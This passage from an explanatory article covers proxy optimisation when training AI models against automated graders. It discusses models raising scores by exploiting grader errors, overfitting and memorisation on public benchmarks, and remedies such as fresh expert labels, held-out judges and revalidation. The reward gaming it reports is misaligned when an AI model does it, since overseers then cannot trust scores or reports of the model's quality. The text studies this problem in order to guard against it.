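*A* is √2 times the correlation between the proxy and the human ratings, times the standard deviation of those ratings. *B* depends on how good the items with extreme proxy scores are. The researchers estimated both from 30% of the items and predicted the effect of giving more weight to high-scoring items among the rest. Including *B* made the predictions 8% to 44% more accurate at the strongest optimisation they tested, so the correlation alone leaves out useful information.

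That optimisation was still very gentle, with a *K* of 0.1. Choosing the better of two answers already gives a *K* of about 0.19, so the human ratings cover only the beginning of the curve. In the experiments by Gao, Aouad and Liu, scores rose much further or fell, but a model stood in for people. It is therefore uncertain where human ratings would start to fall.

The comparison with the balance board fails a third time here, because models are often optimised against the errors in their measure, which seldom happens to patients. Training on a grader makes every kind of high-scoring answer more likely, including those that score highly only because the grader is wrong. This is something like searching through thousands of postures for the ones that the board measures wrongly, which rehabilitation doesn't involve. A patient could learn to stand rigidly to reduce their sway, but a force plate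 would record the same posture, so the board and the plate would still agree.

### Tuning to a public benchmark

A developer can produce a misleading score without training on the grader. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a system on a benchmark of 500 questions, and each version has a true accuracy of 50%. Chance typically moves each score by about 2.2 percentage points. If the results are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 54%. Versions of one system usually fail on many of the same questions, so the real effect is smaller, but it can still exceed the gap between adjacent systems on a leaderboard.

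Gao and colleagues describe this kind of overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is the score on a limited set of questions. Testing the winning version on new questions removes the advantage it gained by luck. New questions also help against memorised answers, which OpenAI found in its audit of coding benchmarks. They don't help if the version won by giving answers the judge overrates, because the same judge will grade the new ones.

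### Fresh labels, a second grader and revalidation

The most direct remedy is to have experts label answers from the trained model. Labels collected before training aren't a substitute, because they cover mistakes the model may no longer make and miss new ones. Labeling 200 new answers, the number that left a margin of about 7 points for Model B, would take 200 hours at an hour per answer.

The developer can also use fresh labels to train a new proxy and then continue optimising. Gao and colleagues calculate the benefit of dividing reinforcement learning into *k* rounds, with a new proxy for each:

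extra gain = β√*K* × log *k*

Each doubling of the number of labelling rounds adds the same improvement, so going from two rounds to four adds as much as going from one to two. The calculation assumes α and β stay the same in every round, which the researchers didn't test.

An easier precaution is to keep one grader out of training and use it only to check the result. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) updates the grader along with the model. Its main results use DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, and the researchers then had GPT-4.1 score the same answers. Their method still came first on all four benchmarks. This check takes only computing time, but it can't expose an error that both judges share. GPT-4.1 was also the benchmark judge in the study by Liu and colleagues, where its high scores were wrong.

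Developers can also limit optimisation, commonly by subtracting a penalty that grows with *K* from the score. In Gao's experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, and Liu and colleagues found that it did not prevent the collapse. Stopping early works only if developers know when to stop, and they can't tell from the proxy score because it keeps rising.

Periodic revalidation can show when quality starts to fall. The developer saves versions of the model during training and has experts grade a sample from each. With 100 labels per version, the margin of error is about 10 points, so five checks require 500 labels and reveal only large changes. Choi and colleagues recommend a new calibration whenever the grader, its prompt or the scoring rule changes. If only the questions or answers have changed, they suggest a small pilot first. If the developer collects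 a second rating for each of 300 items, it can reuse those ratings for other graders as long as the items and the human standard stay the same.

Expert checks often come at the end because they are expensive. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a model trained with automated grading to write research plans. Experts were scarce and expensive, so they assessed plans in only one field, machine learning, and only after the final model was ready. They generally preferred its plans, though training had also made the plans more complicated. The experts would have had to grade an earlier version's plans too to find out whether it had struck a better balance.
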